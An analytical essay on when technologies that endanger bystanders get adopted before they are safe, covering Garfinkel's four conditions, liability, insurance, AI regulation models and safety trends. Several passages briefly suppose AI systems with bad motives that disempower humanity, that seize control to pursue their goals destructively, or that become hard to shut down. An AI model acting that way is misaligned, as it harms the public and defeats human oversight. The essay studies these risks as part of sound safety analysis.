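# When a technology that endangers bystanders is adopted before it is safe

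## The claim and the terms it needs

Most technologies occasionally injure or kill someone, and people adopt them anyway because the benefits are worth it. But when the people who benefit are not the people who get hurt, someone may have good private reasons to adopt a technology that does society more harm through accidents than good. Ben Garfinkel, writing as bgarfinkel, explained when this can happen in a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can. He introduced himself in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* as a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. The post's examples include an aeroplane that may crash and a virus that may escape from a laboratory.

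People will not fly if the risk of dying in a crash far outweighs what the flight is worth to them. Otherwise they will fly, and a few will die, but travellers will still benefit on average. Garfinkel concludes that aeroplanes do not make the world worse in either case. The people who decide whether to fly are the ones who would die, so their own caution limits the damage. This assumes that travellers have a fair idea of the risk, which is not always true. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2022), the fire that brought down ValuJet Flight 592 came from old oxygen canisters in the forward hold. The 105 passengers who died could hardly have known about the canisters when they bought their tickets. Garfinkel's claim allows for some such cases, because he holds only that a technology of this kind can hardly make the world *much* worse, and passengers who hear of enough crashes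 can stop flying.

Garfinkel contrasts bridges that might collapse, which mostly endanger the people on them, with laboratory viruses that could infect people outside. The people who run a laboratory weigh the value of the research to them against the risk of infecting themselves. They consider the risk to outsiders only as far as they care about those outsiders or have to answer to them. They may therefore go ahead with research whose expected harm to outsiders is far greater than its value.

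### Users, bystanders and their risks

A *user* is the person, firm or state that decides whether to use a technology and benefits from it. A *bystander* is anyone harmed by an accident who neither chose the use nor gains from it. Both terms are defined for a particular use, so the same person can be both. For example, a motorist is the user of her own car and a bystander to the lorry in the next lane. The *private benefit* is what one unit of use is worth to its user, not counting harm from accidents.

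Accident losses divide the same way. *Own risk* is the user's expected loss, which is the probability of an accident times what the user would lose in it. *External risk* is that probability times what bystanders would lose. External risk is one kind of *externality*. *Patent Law's Externality Asymmetry* (Lee, 2022) uses that term for benefits and harms that a decision-maker imposes on third parties without charge or compensation. The lack of compensation matters because a firm that must pay in full for the harm its accidents do to others, and has the money to pay, bears the external risk as its own and has reason to take care accordingly.

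*Unsafe adoption* is use that benefits the user on balance even though own risk and external risk together exceed the private benefit. Dangerous technologies do not always lead to it, as the aeroplane shows. A technology that almost never fails can lead to it if the rare failure would hurt enough people. Lee's definition also covers benefits to outsiders, which complicate the account. If a laboratory's research yields a vaccine for everybody, anyone judging whether society lost by the research has to count the vaccine too.

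Garfinkel's post is about what could make the world much worse for a long time. Many cases of unsafe adoption might have effects that are neither that severe nor that long-lasting.

### Why the harm might not last

Garfinkel argues that a technology can cause serious accident harm only if the risk falls mainly on non-users. He doubts that this condition is often sufficient, partly because danger deters users. A less safe technology threatens more harm to outsiders, but it also gives people less incentive to develop or use it. This deterrent works through the user's own risk. A higher chance of an accident raises the user's expected loss along with everyone else's, since an escaped virus may well infect the staff first, and a company whose reactor melts down loses the reactor. The deterrent is weak when the user is far from the accident and will never bear the losses it causes.

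The other reason is that external risk should shrink as a technology matures. Garfinkel regards removing accident risk as largely an engineering problem, and one that everybody has some incentive to solve. How quickly the risk shrinks depends on the *safety trend*, the rate at which the accident probability per unit of use falls. He allows an exception if people lose the ability to modify the technology early on, for example because it has killed them all. Otherwise the danger eventually ends, and what matters is how much damage accidents do before the technology becomes safe. Garfinkel later applied similar thinking to AI in a talk that Alexander (2023) wrote up in *Catastrophic Risks from Unsafe AI*, where the aim was to lower the peak of a risk curve and make risk fall faster.

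*The Epistemic Value of Cautionary Tales* recounts a case that went roughly as Garfinkel would expect. Someone at the Browns Ferry nuclear station held a candle inside a wall to look for ventilation leaks and started a fire that heavily damaged the plant's control systems. Human action and conservative design averted a meltdown. The industry then redesigned and rebuilt American nuclear plants to prevent and contain fires, but this took ten years and uncounted millions of dollars, and it depended on everyone having survived the accident that prompted it.

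Organisations can learn the same lessons from smaller failures, with less harm. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, proposes that encouraging staff to report more incidents will start a cycle of improvement in which incidents become less severe and the risk of disaster falls. This is a plausible way for safety to improve over time, but it works only where there are small failures to report before the large one.

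### Competition and the four conditions

Another forum member replied that Garfinkel was right, all else equal, but that relative gains and other competitive pressures could outweigh a user's reasons for caution. A *relative gain* is an advantage that comes from a rival's loss and so adds nothing to the total, but it is worth as much to the user as any other benefit. A firm that takes a competitor's customers benefits whether or not the public is better served, and it may take a risk to win them that it would not take for the sake of the product alone.

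The replier's example was the American practice of keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air, where policymakers accepted some risk of accidents in exchange for military capability. The example also counts against the idea that safety will improve because everyone has an incentive to improve it. A country under the bombers' route had the incentive, but it could not build a safer substitute or make the United States stop. The replier accepted Garfinkel's points in principle, and agreed that the United States did eventually move to less risky systems, but still found his view too optimistic when competition is involved.

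Rivals may take such risks for very little gain. In a separate note on the same forum, Cullen relays an author's account, from a podcast, of how aggressively the Soviet Union cut corners on safety in its space programme to stay ahead of the United States. According to that account, the main motive was Khrushchev's wish for as many "firsts" as possible. The report is second-hand and concerns one programme. If it is accurate, prestige alone was enough to motivate the risks, and prestige is an almost purely relative gain.

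Garfinkel answered that he did not want to deny that people sometimes have incentives to use technologies unsafe enough to make the world worse. Several things have to be true together, however:

1. Each unit of the technology gives its user a large enough benefit.
2. Each unit exposes its user to a small enough personal risk.
3. Each unit creates a large enough risk for other people.
4. Safety improves slowly enough over time.

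The word "enough" makes the four conditions depend on one another. If the benefit is very large, users will accept a personal risk that would otherwise deter them, which is part of Garfinkel's explanation of why states keep nuclear weapons. If the external risk is very large, it can cause harm even while safety is improving at a respectable pace. It also matters that Garfinkel measures benefit and risk per unit of the technology, because people decide whether to buy a particular car or fund a particular experiment, and nobody decides whether the world will have cars or virus research. Each person compares the private benefit with their own risk, and that comparison is simple enough to write as a formula.

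On this reading, the reply fits within Garfinkel's conditions. Competition increases the benefit to the user, and it may also slow the safety trend if developers who pause to make a product safer fall behind those who do not. The two writers ended by saying they broadly agreed. It is still unclear how often real technologies meet all four conditions, and for how long. Garfinkel thought weapons of mass destruction were somewhat unusual in meeting them, and found it easiest to understand how unsafe AI could cause a lasting catastrophe when the AI resembles such a weapon.

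### Harm from technology that works

Garfinkel is generally more concerned about technologies that harm outsiders while functioning properly than about accidents. The writer Kevin Kelly draws much the same distinction in a passage quoted in *How can we classify negative effects of new technologies*, where class 1 problems come from a technology not working perfectly and class 2 problems come from it working perfectly. Social media can spread misinformation, one of Lee's examples of a negative externality, without any fault in the software. *How can we classify negative effects of new technologies* lists two further kinds of harm that don't require a fault: harmful waste, and effects that are no trouble at small scale but bad at large scale.

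Neither of Garfinkel's two reassurances about accidents applies to these harms. Users have no reason to avoid a product that does what they bought it for, and engineers who make it work better leave the harm unchanged or add to it by attracting more users. Garfinkel therefore finds it easier to see how such a technology could make the world much worse for a long time. The comparison seems right, but it only covers how long each kind of harm is likely to last. A short-lived accident risk can still be the larger of the two if a single accident is bad enough.

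The boundary between the two classes is also blurred. Garfinkel places many nuclear safety problems close to misuse. In these cases the weapon works, but a government uses it when it should not, perhaps because it has misread what another government is doing. People in the blast are bystanders under either classification. But the classification affects what one expects of the safety trend, because a more reliable warhead does not prevent a mistaken order to launch it.

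### Engineering or organisation

The two writers disagreed more plainly about how to prevent accidents. The replier was not sure that this is largely an engineering task, unless engineering includes the social kind. Organisational culture, checklists, maintenance policies and risk assessments seemed just as important to the replier, as did arms control and geopolitics in the nuclear case. Garfinkel thought the answer varied with the technology. He wrote that many accident risks are less social than the nuclear ones, but that all have some social side. Even with a bridge, he noted, people have to trust some organisation to test and maintain it.

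This did not persuade the replier, who had read studies of Chernobyl, nuclear weapons accidents and various other disasters, and had found that social factors played a substantial part in them. Better engineering could have prevented some of these accidents but was sometimes impossible, while it was usually possible to manage the engineering's known limits better. The replier conceded that the cases had not been chosen to be representative.

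Other writing on accidents mostly supports the replier. One of the books behind the remark was *Flirting with Disaster: Why Accidents Are Rarely Accidental*. Wilson's (2009) review lists social, psychological and cultural obstacles to good practice among the book's topics. Cooke cites the presidential commission on Challenger, the space shuttle that exploded just over a minute after take-off in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The commission concluded that neither NASA nor Thiokol, which had designed the seal, responded adequately to internal warnings that the design was faulty. The bad seal was clearly an engineering fault, but the shuttle flew even though people inside the organisations had noticed it.

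Investigators soon identified the physical cause of the ValuJet 592 crash as the canisters and three tyres in the hold. The FAA account also reports the journalist William Langewiesche's 1998 argument that the crash was a "system accident", of a kind that conventional solutions cannot prevent, and that more such accidents would follow. If he was right, the accident rate will level off somewhere above zero, whatever engineers and managers do.

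The dispute matters for the fourth condition. Once engineers have found a better part, a factory can put it in every unit it makes. Careful maintenance and a readiness to act on warnings are harder to copy, because each organisation has to develop them itself and keep them up, and they are easy to neglect when time or money is short. To the extent that safety depends on organisations, it will probably improve more slowly than "largely an engineering problem" implies, and sometimes get worse. But managers still have their own reasons to avoid disasters, so Garfinkel's point about incentives partly holds.

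### What each kind of evidence can show

No single method can test this whole claim. An economic model can show which combinations of benefit, risk and rivalry produce unsafe adoption, but not whether any actual technology has such a combination. Estimates of very small accident probabilities deserve particular suspicion because, as a passage quoted on Garfinkel's forum page points out, the chance of a hidden flaw in the analysis may be much greater than the probability it calculates. Experiments with paid participants can establish whether people impose risks on others when they profit from it, and whether rivalry makes them more willing to do so, although the stakes are small and the setting is artificial. Data such as road deaths can measure the external risk of a technology in use, but only if accidents are common enough to count, which excludes disasters that have never happened. Case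 histories can reveal what decision-makers knew at the time and what they were getting in return for the danger, but people tend to write them about disasters. *Sources of technology failure* (2023) imagines a world in which executives have read four to six detailed studies of major accidents, and suggests the Longford gas plant explosion, Deepwater Horizon and the Boeing 737 MAX, among others. Those studies would teach a reader a lot about how organisations fail, but almost nothing about how often they do. Garfinkel has noticed the same habit in the study of war, where a class might well read a long analysis of the outbreak of the First World War but would be very unlikely to read short descriptions of twenty randomly chosen wars. After he went through brief summaries of disputes between states, including the many that came to nothing, he took more seriously how rarely a crisis turns into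 a war.

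## Theory: one user's choice when others bear the risk

Garfinkel's conditions about benefit, own risk and external risk concern a single decision, and they fit into a short calculation. Let *b* be the private benefit of one use, *p* the probability that the use ends in an accident, *U* what the user loses in that accident and *X* what bystanders lose. Own risk is then *pU* and external risk is *pX*. A user who knows these numbers and considers only her own interest adopts the technology if *b* > *pU*. Society loses by her decision if *b* < *p*(*U* + *X*). Unsafe adoption requires both, so the accident probability has to lie between two thresholds:

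*b*/(*U* + *X*) < *p* < *b*/*U*

When the danger is below the lower threshold, using the technology is worth the risk to everyone taken together. The user avoids it when the danger is above the upper threshold, because it is then too dangerous for her.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that using a technology once is worth $100 to the user, and that an accident would lose the user $10,000 and bystanders $90,000. A user who considers only their own expected losses will use it if the chance of an accident is below 1%, although the expected losses to everyone exceed the benefit once that chance is above 0.1%.

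| Accident probability | Own risk | External risk | Net result for the user | Net result for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $5 | $45 | +$95 | +$50 |
| 0.1% | $10 | $90 | +$90 | $0 |
| 0.5% | $50 | $450 | +$50 | −$400 |
| 0.9% | $90 | $810 | +$10 | −$800 |
| 2% | $200 | $1,800 | −$100 (no use) | −$1,900 if anyone used it |

At 0.5% the user gains $50, bystanders lose $450 and society loses $400. At 2% each use would do far more damage, but nobody would use the technology. Society therefore loses the most just below 1%, where the user barely gains from using it.

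The net loss from one use is *p*(*U* + *X*) − *b*, which grows with *p*, but the user gives up the technology if *p* exceeds *b*/*U*. Substituting *b*/*U* for *p* gives a maximum loss of *b* × *X*/*U*, which is $900 here. If *X* is zero, as with Garfinkel's aeroplane, the maximum loss is also zero.

Doubling both *U* and *X* leaves the ceiling unchanged, because users then tolerate only half the accident probability. Garfinkel relies on this deterrent. Doubling *X* alone raises the ceiling to $1,800, and so does doubling *b*, since people accept more danger for a more useful product. The ceiling applies to a single use, so a million uses could cost society up to $900 million. The ceiling offers very little protection against a catastrophe. A laboratory worker can lose only her own life, but if the virus she releases could kill a million other people, *X*/*U* is about a million.

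This analysis describes a single moment, though *p* usually falls as a technology matures. It also makes three assumptions that are not quite true of real people: that the user knows her own risk, pays nothing for the harm she does to bystanders, and does not care about them.

### Users who misjudge their own risk

Suppose the user believes accidents are half as likely as they really are. She now keeps using the technology until the true probability reaches 2%, and society's maximum average loss rises from $900 to $1,900. At a true probability of 1.5%, she expects to gain $25, but on average she loses $50 and bystanders lose $1,350.

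Her mistake also removes the guarantee for technologies that endanger only their users. If *X* is zero and she makes the same misjudgment, the maximum loss is $100 per use instead of zero. The passengers on ValuJet 592 were in roughly this position. How long such a loss lasts depends on how quickly people discover the danger, which is fairly easy when the victims are other customers like themselves.

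Exaggerated fear has the opposite effect, so a public that overestimates a danger to itself may unintentionally protect other people. A user who thinks accidents are twice as likely as they are stops at 0.5%, and the ceiling falls to $400. If she overestimates the probability tenfold, she stops at 0.1%, which is where society would want her to stop. If she overestimates it further, she gives up uses that would have been worthwhile for society as a whole.

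### Liability, insurance and bargaining

The law can give the user a better reason to stop by making her pay for bystanders' losses. If she has to pay damages of *D* after an accident, she adopts only when *b* > *p*(*U* + *D*). When *D* equals *X*, her threshold falls from 1% to 0.1%, the same as society's. The legal economist Shavell (2005) shows more generally that people who must pay for all the harm they cause take up an activity only if its benefit exceeds the expected harm, and that they also take the right amount of care.

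American courts go some way towards this. According to Stein (2017), they hold people liable for harm, however large the benefit, if they pursued a purely private benefit and exposed someone else to a "nonreciprocal" risk, meaning one the victim does not impose in return. Stein thinks this discourages some activities whose benefits outweigh the loss of safety, which would mean that the rule, where it works, protects bystanders too much.

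Liability often does not work. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody brings to court, from the "judgment proof" injurer, who does not pay the appropriate award. Suppose victims successfully sue after only one accident in ten. The user's expected damages then fall from $90,000 to $9,000 per accident. If the probability of an accident is 0.5%, her expected losses are $50 from harm to herself and $45 in damages. She goes ahead because her $100 benefit exceeds these losses by $5.

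Victims may fail to sue because they cannot trace the harm, as when an infection could have come from several places, or because each of them loses too little to justify hiring a lawyer. If the $90,000 is spread over a million people, each loses nine cents.

Now suppose that victims always sue, but the user has only $20,000 left to pay them. Her threshold is one third of 1%. She declines the use at 0.5%, which is an improvement, but at 0.3% she still accepts it and society loses $200. Liability becomes less effective as the potential harm grows. If bystanders stood to lose $9 million, society would want her to stop at about 0.001%, but she would still have only $20,000 to lose in court, so her threshold would stay at one third of 1%. The accident may also destroy property that she would have used to pay the victims.

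Insurance can fill part of this gap. At a 0.5% accident probability, full cover would cost at least $450, and a user who has to pay that for a $100 benefit gives up the activity. But a user with $20,000 to lose has no good reason to buy full cover voluntarily, because it would save her only $100 in expected damages. This is an argument for compulsory insurance. Shavell examines such requirements, along with rules that people must own a minimum amount of assets to engage in an activity, and notes that they also help victims get compensation.

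Compulsory insurance has weaknesses of its own. An insured user has less reason to be careful unless the insurer can observe what she does and adjust her premium. Insurers may also refuse to provide cover. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) mentions recent efforts by major insurers to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies.

In principle the bystanders could pay the user to stop. At 0.5% the use is worth $50 to her after subtracting her own risk and costs them $450, so any payment between those sums leaves both sides better off. Two neighbours might well reach such a deal, but a million strangers almost certainly would not, since each would save about a twentieth of a cent and can hope that the others will pay. People who do not know they are in danger, or who are not yet born, cannot bargain at all.

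A government can instead regulate the activity directly. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether injurers can pay in full, whether they may escape suit, what each system costs to administer, and whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk. The first two are the failures of liability described above. An official who knows less than the user may forbid something harmless or permit something dangerous, so the failure of liability does not by itself show that regulation will do better.

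### Users who care about bystanders

Concern for other people enters the calculation in the same way as damages. If the user counts a dollar lost by bystanders as ten cents of her own, then at 0.5% she adds $45 to her own risk of $50 and just barely decides to go ahead. If she counts it as 12 cents, she refuses. In this example, modest concern is enough to prevent a loss of $400.

*Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), written primarily by Katja Grace, argues that people may deploy an AI system known to threaten humanity even if they strongly want humanity to survive. Grace is responding to the objection that almost nobody would deploy such a system. She argues that a person might do so if the system benefits them materially, if disaster is only possible or far in the future, and if they do not value humanity's survival *radically* more than their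 other interests.

In one of her examples, a client can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human lawyer for $10,000. The client believes that AI lawyers are agents with bad motives and that the money flowing to such systems is gradually disempowering humanity, and she cares about this. But hiring one herself would add very little to the problem, and she is not willing to pay the extra $9,900 to avoid it.

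Some invented figures show how far her interest can differ from society's. Suppose saving humanity is worth $10 million to her, which is more than most people earn in a lifetime. She will then use the AI lawyer, and save $9,900, unless her case alone raises the chance of disaster by more than about one in a thousand. Now suppose disaster would cost each of eight billion people $1 million. Society then loses if her case raises the chance by more than about one in 800 billion. If the increase is between those two probabilities, she will adopt the technology when it is unsafe to do so, even though she cares a great deal about saving humanity.

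The result depends heavily on how she values humanity. If she puts a single value on its survival, as I just assumed, the gap is enormous.

That changes if she adds up the losses of everyone affected. If she counted each stranger's loss as even a thousandth of her own, she would refuse once her case raised the chance by more than about one in 800 million. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of a thousand instead of 800 million. Grace's argument therefore applies only to people whose concern does not grow in proportion to the number at risk. Such people are probably common. Grace points out that few people give away much of what they own, even though the money would do more good for someone poorer.

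In Grace's other example, someone must choose between deploying the largest AI model yet and trying to call off the project. He thinks models become an existential threat at some scale, but he is very unsure which, and he gives this model a 1% chance of being that threat. He values the future of humanity a lot, though not ten times more than his career, and calling off the project would badly damage that career. A 1% chance of losing something worth less than ten careers is an expected loss of less than a tenth of a career, so he deploys. He would have to value humanity's future a hundred times as much as his career to give up the whole career over a 1% risk. In a world of eight billion people, a 1% chance that everyone dies means 80 million expected deaths.

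The user would presumably die with everybody else, so the risk to himself should restrain him too. Grace answers that in many scenarios the disaster comes decades after the decisions that caused it. She also expects such choices to be common because people give little weight to future strangers, many say they do not intrinsically care whether humanity lasts, and AI systems can serve someone's short-term goals well while harming society later. For example, a coal company might profit for years from a system that aggressively pursues coal mining before the system gains enough control to mine destructively. These reasons are plausible, but Grace offers little evidence for them, and the timing argument fails if the disaster comes soon enough to harm the people who decide.

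### When others would do it anyway

Grace adds that coordination problems make these choices even more common. If a person expects others to do the same harm whether or not she takes part, she prevents little of it by abstaining. This replaceability can cancel even complete concern for others. Consider a user who counts bystanders' losses exactly like her own. At an accident probability of 0.5%, the expected loss is $500, of which $50 is hers and $450 is bystanders', and she refuses. If she believes that nine tenths of the external risk would arise without her, she counts only $45 of the bystanders' share. Her total falls to $95 and she accepts, just like the user who valued bystanders' losses at a tenth of her own.

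Grace offers the argument as an account of incentives, and only the user's belief matters for predicting what she does. Whether the argument also justifies the act depends on whether her belief is true and on exactly what would happen if she did not act.

Sometimes another laboratory really would do the dangerous work if the first one refused. A sponsor may be determined to fund a single dangerous experiment, with an equally careful laboratory next in line. Refusing then changes who gets the money but leaves bystanders in the same danger. If the next laboratory is careless, accepting may protect them. This reasoning should satisfy someone who judges acts by their consequences, but it will not satisfy people who think it wrong in itself to take part in something harmful.

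The case is different if ten laboratories each run their own experiment. A laboratory that drops out then removes a tenth of the danger, even if the other nine carry on. It is easy to confuse this with the case where another laboratory would run the same experiment in its place. If all ten make this mistake at the figures above, they count $450 of external risk in total, while bystanders face $4,500.

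In Grace's own, harder case, many people decide independently whether to use dangerously misaligned AI systems, and each believes that the others will use them enough to destroy humanity in the long run. If they are right, no one person's use changes the outcome, so even those who would refuse if the decision were theirs alone have a reason to go ahead. But they are right only because so many of them act on the belief. The argument may excuse one person who cannot influence the rest, but it cannot justify what they do together, and it is no objection to a law or agreement that would stop them all at once.

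Partial replaceability is also a weaker excuse than it may seem. Suppose the man with the 1% model is 90% sure that someone else would deploy an equally dangerous one. His own deployment then adds a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of extinction, which is still an expected eight million deaths. He would also profit from overestimating the chance that someone else would deploy. Experiments with paid participants can test whether people do more harm when they think they are replaceable.

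### A model of AI regulation

The model by Guerreiro and colleagues has the same structure as the adoption inequality, with uncertainty and testing added. It has a single AI developer and *N* identical households. Each household that buys the algorithm benefits from it but may suffer "internal" harm, such as being manipulated into bad decisions. Every household, whether it buys or not, suffers "external" harm from other people's use, such as political polarisation. The developer charges the most that households will pay, which is the algorithm's value to them minus the internal harm they expect.

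Let *v* be that price and *h* the external harm that one licence is expected to do to each household. A developer who suffers the same harm as each household releases the algorithm if *v* is at least *h*, but society gains only if *v* is at least (*N* + 1)*h*. When *h* lies between *v*/(*N* + 1) and *v*, the developer releases an algorithm that does society more harm than good. These two limits differ by a factor of ten with nine households, as in the $100 example, and by a factor of millions with millions of households. Guerreiro and colleagues also consider a developer who does not suffer the external harm. This developer considers only the price, and so releases the algorithm however much it harms others.

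Guerreiro and colleagues find that private and social incentives diverge further when households ignore the internal harm than when there is external harm alone. Households that ignore the internal harm pay the algorithm's full value, so the developer no longer loses revenue by selling something bad for its buyers. The developer bears at least part of the external harm in one version of the model, but it never bears the internal harm.

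The developer can also sell the algorithm to a limited group first, learn something about the harm, and then decide whether to release it to everyone or withdraw it. A developer who expects to be hurt enough by the external harm does this voluntarily. A planner acting for society would test in more cases and generally on fewer people, because test users also harm everyone else. Testing is useful only if the developer can still withdraw the product. If release is irreversible, the best policy in the model is to permit only algorithms whose expected benefit already exceeds their expected harm to everyone.

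Full liability solves the problem when developer and society agree about the risk. It fails when the developer is more optimistic than society, because a developer who expects no harm expects to pay no damages. It also fails when the law caps payments at the developer's revenue, for the same reason it failed with the user who had only $20,000. The regulator could instead charge for expected harm in advance and correct for the developer's optimism. But optimists would owe more under such a tax, so every developer would have reason to overstate its concern about the risk.

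Guerreiro and colleagues favour a two-stage rule instead. The regulator first permits full release or limits the algorithm to a test group, then approves or withdraws it based on the results. In their model, this achieves the best possible outcome according to the regulator's beliefs, without anyone having to find out what the developer believes, and it still works when liability is capped. But if the optimistic developer is right about the risk, the rule holds back algorithms that would have done more good than harm.

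The paper's conclusion also changed between versions. In the December 2023 version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found regulatory approval insufficient on its own and recommended combining mandatory testing with liability, which came close to the best outcome when testing was cheap. In a September 2024 revision, they preferred testing and approval but warned that developers might still choose designs that were too novel and too risky. Developers can expect such a design to be approved because, once they have paid for it, a regulator who finds it useful on balance has no reason to refuse it.

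In a numerical example in the same revision, the developer chooses an innovation level of 0.6 and releases the algorithm to everyone at once. A planner who had to release without testing would choose only 0.16, but one who could test first would choose 10.7, because the planner could then withdraw a design that turned out badly. In the 2026 model, the developer starts with a finished algorithm and no longer chooses how novel to make it. The stronger result for the two-stage rule therefore applies only to algorithms that already exist, and does not show whether developers would build the right ones.

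## Theory: how fast safety has to improve

The calculation for a single use held the accident probability fixed. Suppose instead that it falls at a steady rate *g*, so that after *t* years it equals its starting value times e^(−*gt*). Unsafe adoption begins when *p* drops below the user's threshold, *b*/*U*, and ends when it drops below society's, *b*/(*U* + *X*). The starting threshold is 1 + *X*/*U* times the final one, so unsafe adoption lasts

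ln(1 + *X*/*U*)/*g*

In the $100 example, the probability *p* has to fall tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, which takes 3.3 halvings. Unsafe adoption therefore lasts 16.6 years if *p* halves every 5 years, and about 66 years if *p* halves every 20.

The benefit does not appear in the formula. People start using a more useful technology earlier, while it is more dangerous, but it also becomes worthwhile for society earlier by the same amount. Society's total loss over the period, however, is proportional to the benefit. With one use a year, the loss is (*b*/*g*)(*X*/*U* − ln(1 + *X*/*U*)), or about $4,800 if *p* halves every 5 years and $19,300 if it halves every 20. Later uses bring a net gain of at most $100 each, so even on the faster trend society needs about another 55 years to recover its loss, ignoring interest.

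Larger external risks lengthen the period of unsafe adoption only a little. For the laboratory virus, where *X*/*U* was about a million, *p* has to halve 20 times, which takes a century at 5 years per halving. That is only six times as long as in the $100 example, although bystanders' losses are over 100,000 times larger relative to the user's. This supports Garfinkel's view that accident risks tend to be temporary, but people would still live for a century with a virus that could kill a million of them. The formula also assumes that *p* keeps falling. In the $100 example, unsafe adoption would never end if *p* levelled off at 0.2%.

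Safety progress can also make things worse before it makes them better. In the $100 example, cutting the accident probability from 2% to just under 1% turns a technology that nobody uses into one that costs society almost $900 per use. Philip Trammell's Effective Altruism Forum post *Notes on risk compensation* gives aeroplanes as a real example. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, he writes, no one would use them and there would be fewer crashes. Further safety work then made each flight far less likely to crash. Developers could avoid this harmful stage by getting from 1% to 0.1% in testing, before they sell anything, but users are already willing to pay at 1%.

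### What makes safety improve

Some of the improvement comes from accidents, as with the redesign of American nuclear plants after the Browns Ferry fire. If engineers learn enough from each accident to halve *p*, a technology that starts at 1% needs four accidents to get below 0.1%, which takes 1,500 uses on average. A technology with a million uses a year would have those accidents within a day, though the redesigns would take longer. A laboratory that ran ten experiments a year would need 150 years. Learning from accidents therefore works much better for cars than for rare and very dangerous experiments.

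The rest has to come from deliberate effort, and someone has to pay for it. At an accident probability of 0.5%, a device that halves the probability saves the user $25 and bystanders $225 per use. If the device costs $40 per use, a self-interested user won't buy it, even though society would gain a net $210. Liability can give her a reason to buy it, but it may also discourage innovation. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Joshua Gans, 2024) cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting on implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability.

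Users will more readily pay for features that protect only themselves, but such features can prolong the danger to everyone else. If a feature halves *U* without changing *p* or *X*, users will tolerate an accident probability of 2%, the maximum loss to society will double to $1,800 per use, and unsafe adoption will last 21 years instead of 16.6.

Even useful inventions take time to spread. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety agency, estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 115 lives in 1960 and 27,621 in 2012. Few people wore lap belts in 1960, but by 2012 most cars had many safety technologies and 86% of people on the road wore belts.

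For some technologies, nobody knows even roughly how safety is changing. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much protection AI safety research provides. He asks how productive that research would have to be for a developer to keep two promises. The first is to keep the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that a disaster occurs given that none has occurred yet, at or below about 1% a month. The second is to reach every level of capability no more than a year later than it would have at full speed.

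In his scenario, the final model without protection would have a hazard rate 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the rate about 5.8 times. Even with all the developer's computing power, that takes at least 17 of the 30 months allowed for the whole project. If the research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. These figures rest on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, so they are more an illustration of the method than a prediction.

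Li Gan also shows that slowing down can increase the total danger. He separates *state hazard*, which builds up as long as a dangerous system exists, from *step hazard*, which comes with each advance to a stronger system. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, so it adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but the existing systems remain dangerous. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two rival firms, also has existing systems remain dangerous during a pause. Delay reduces the total danger only if people use the time to make the technology safer or to learn whether it is dangerous at all.

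### When the first accident is too late

People can learn from an accident only if they survive it and can still change what they are doing. If the first accident kills everyone, experience never halves *p* even once. Smaller failures may give a warning, but only if they have the same causes as the large one.

A clean record is weak evidence of safety when even a dangerous technology would rarely cause a disaster. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry a 1% chance of disaster each year. If it is dangerous, it still has about a 60% chance of getting through 50 years without a disaster. After 50 such years, the probability that it is dangerous has therefore fallen only from 50% to about 38%.

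An accident can also reveal a danger too late for people to respond easily, even if it doesn't kill everyone. In a talk that Alexander wrote up, Garfinkel imagined a catastrophe in which people discover the harm after AI systems have become so deeply integrated into society that they are difficult to shut down.

### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) work out how quickly a society should adopt a technology like this. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. At first nobody knows whether the new one can cause a disaster. If it can, the disaster arrives at a random time and does damage in every sector that has switched, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. They suggest, for example, that secondary schools might keep using language models even after it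 became clear that students were learning less. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it.

Society learns about the danger simply by waiting. In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

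A sector should switch to the new technology when the extra output it would get now exceeds the expected loss from being caught by a disaster. That expected loss is the chance that a disaster is coming, multiplied by the rate at which it would arrive, the chance that the sector could not switch back, and the present value of what it would then lose. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage therefore switch first.

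Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up, even though learning eventually slows down. Halving the chance of a disaster roughly doubles the damage society can risk in the next sector. If that limit rises from one unit to two and then to four, the second step covers twice as wide a range of damages as the first. Acemoglu and Lensman spread sectors evenly over that range, so the second step also brings in twice as many sectors.

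In the example, the old technology improves by 2% a year and society discounts the future at 4% a year. Damage in a sector ranges from one to five times its output, and half the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The two technologies start out equally good. Acemoglu and Lensman report that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. The other dates below are calculated from their formulas.

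| Approximate year | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sectors should switch | 18 | 9 |
| Half the sectors should have switched | 35 | 48 |
| All sectors should have switched | 43 | 59 |
| All sectors have switched if firms decide | 31 | 40 |

Surprisingly, the technology that improves faster takes longer to spread, even though it overtakes the old one sooner and the first switch comes earlier. One reason is that faster improvement makes an irreversible disaster much worse. With a 4% discount rate, damage that grows by 2.6% a year forever is worth about 71 times the first year's damage, while damage that grows by 3.8% is worth 500 times the first year's damage. Waiting also loses relatively little of the benefit, because most of it lies far in the future.

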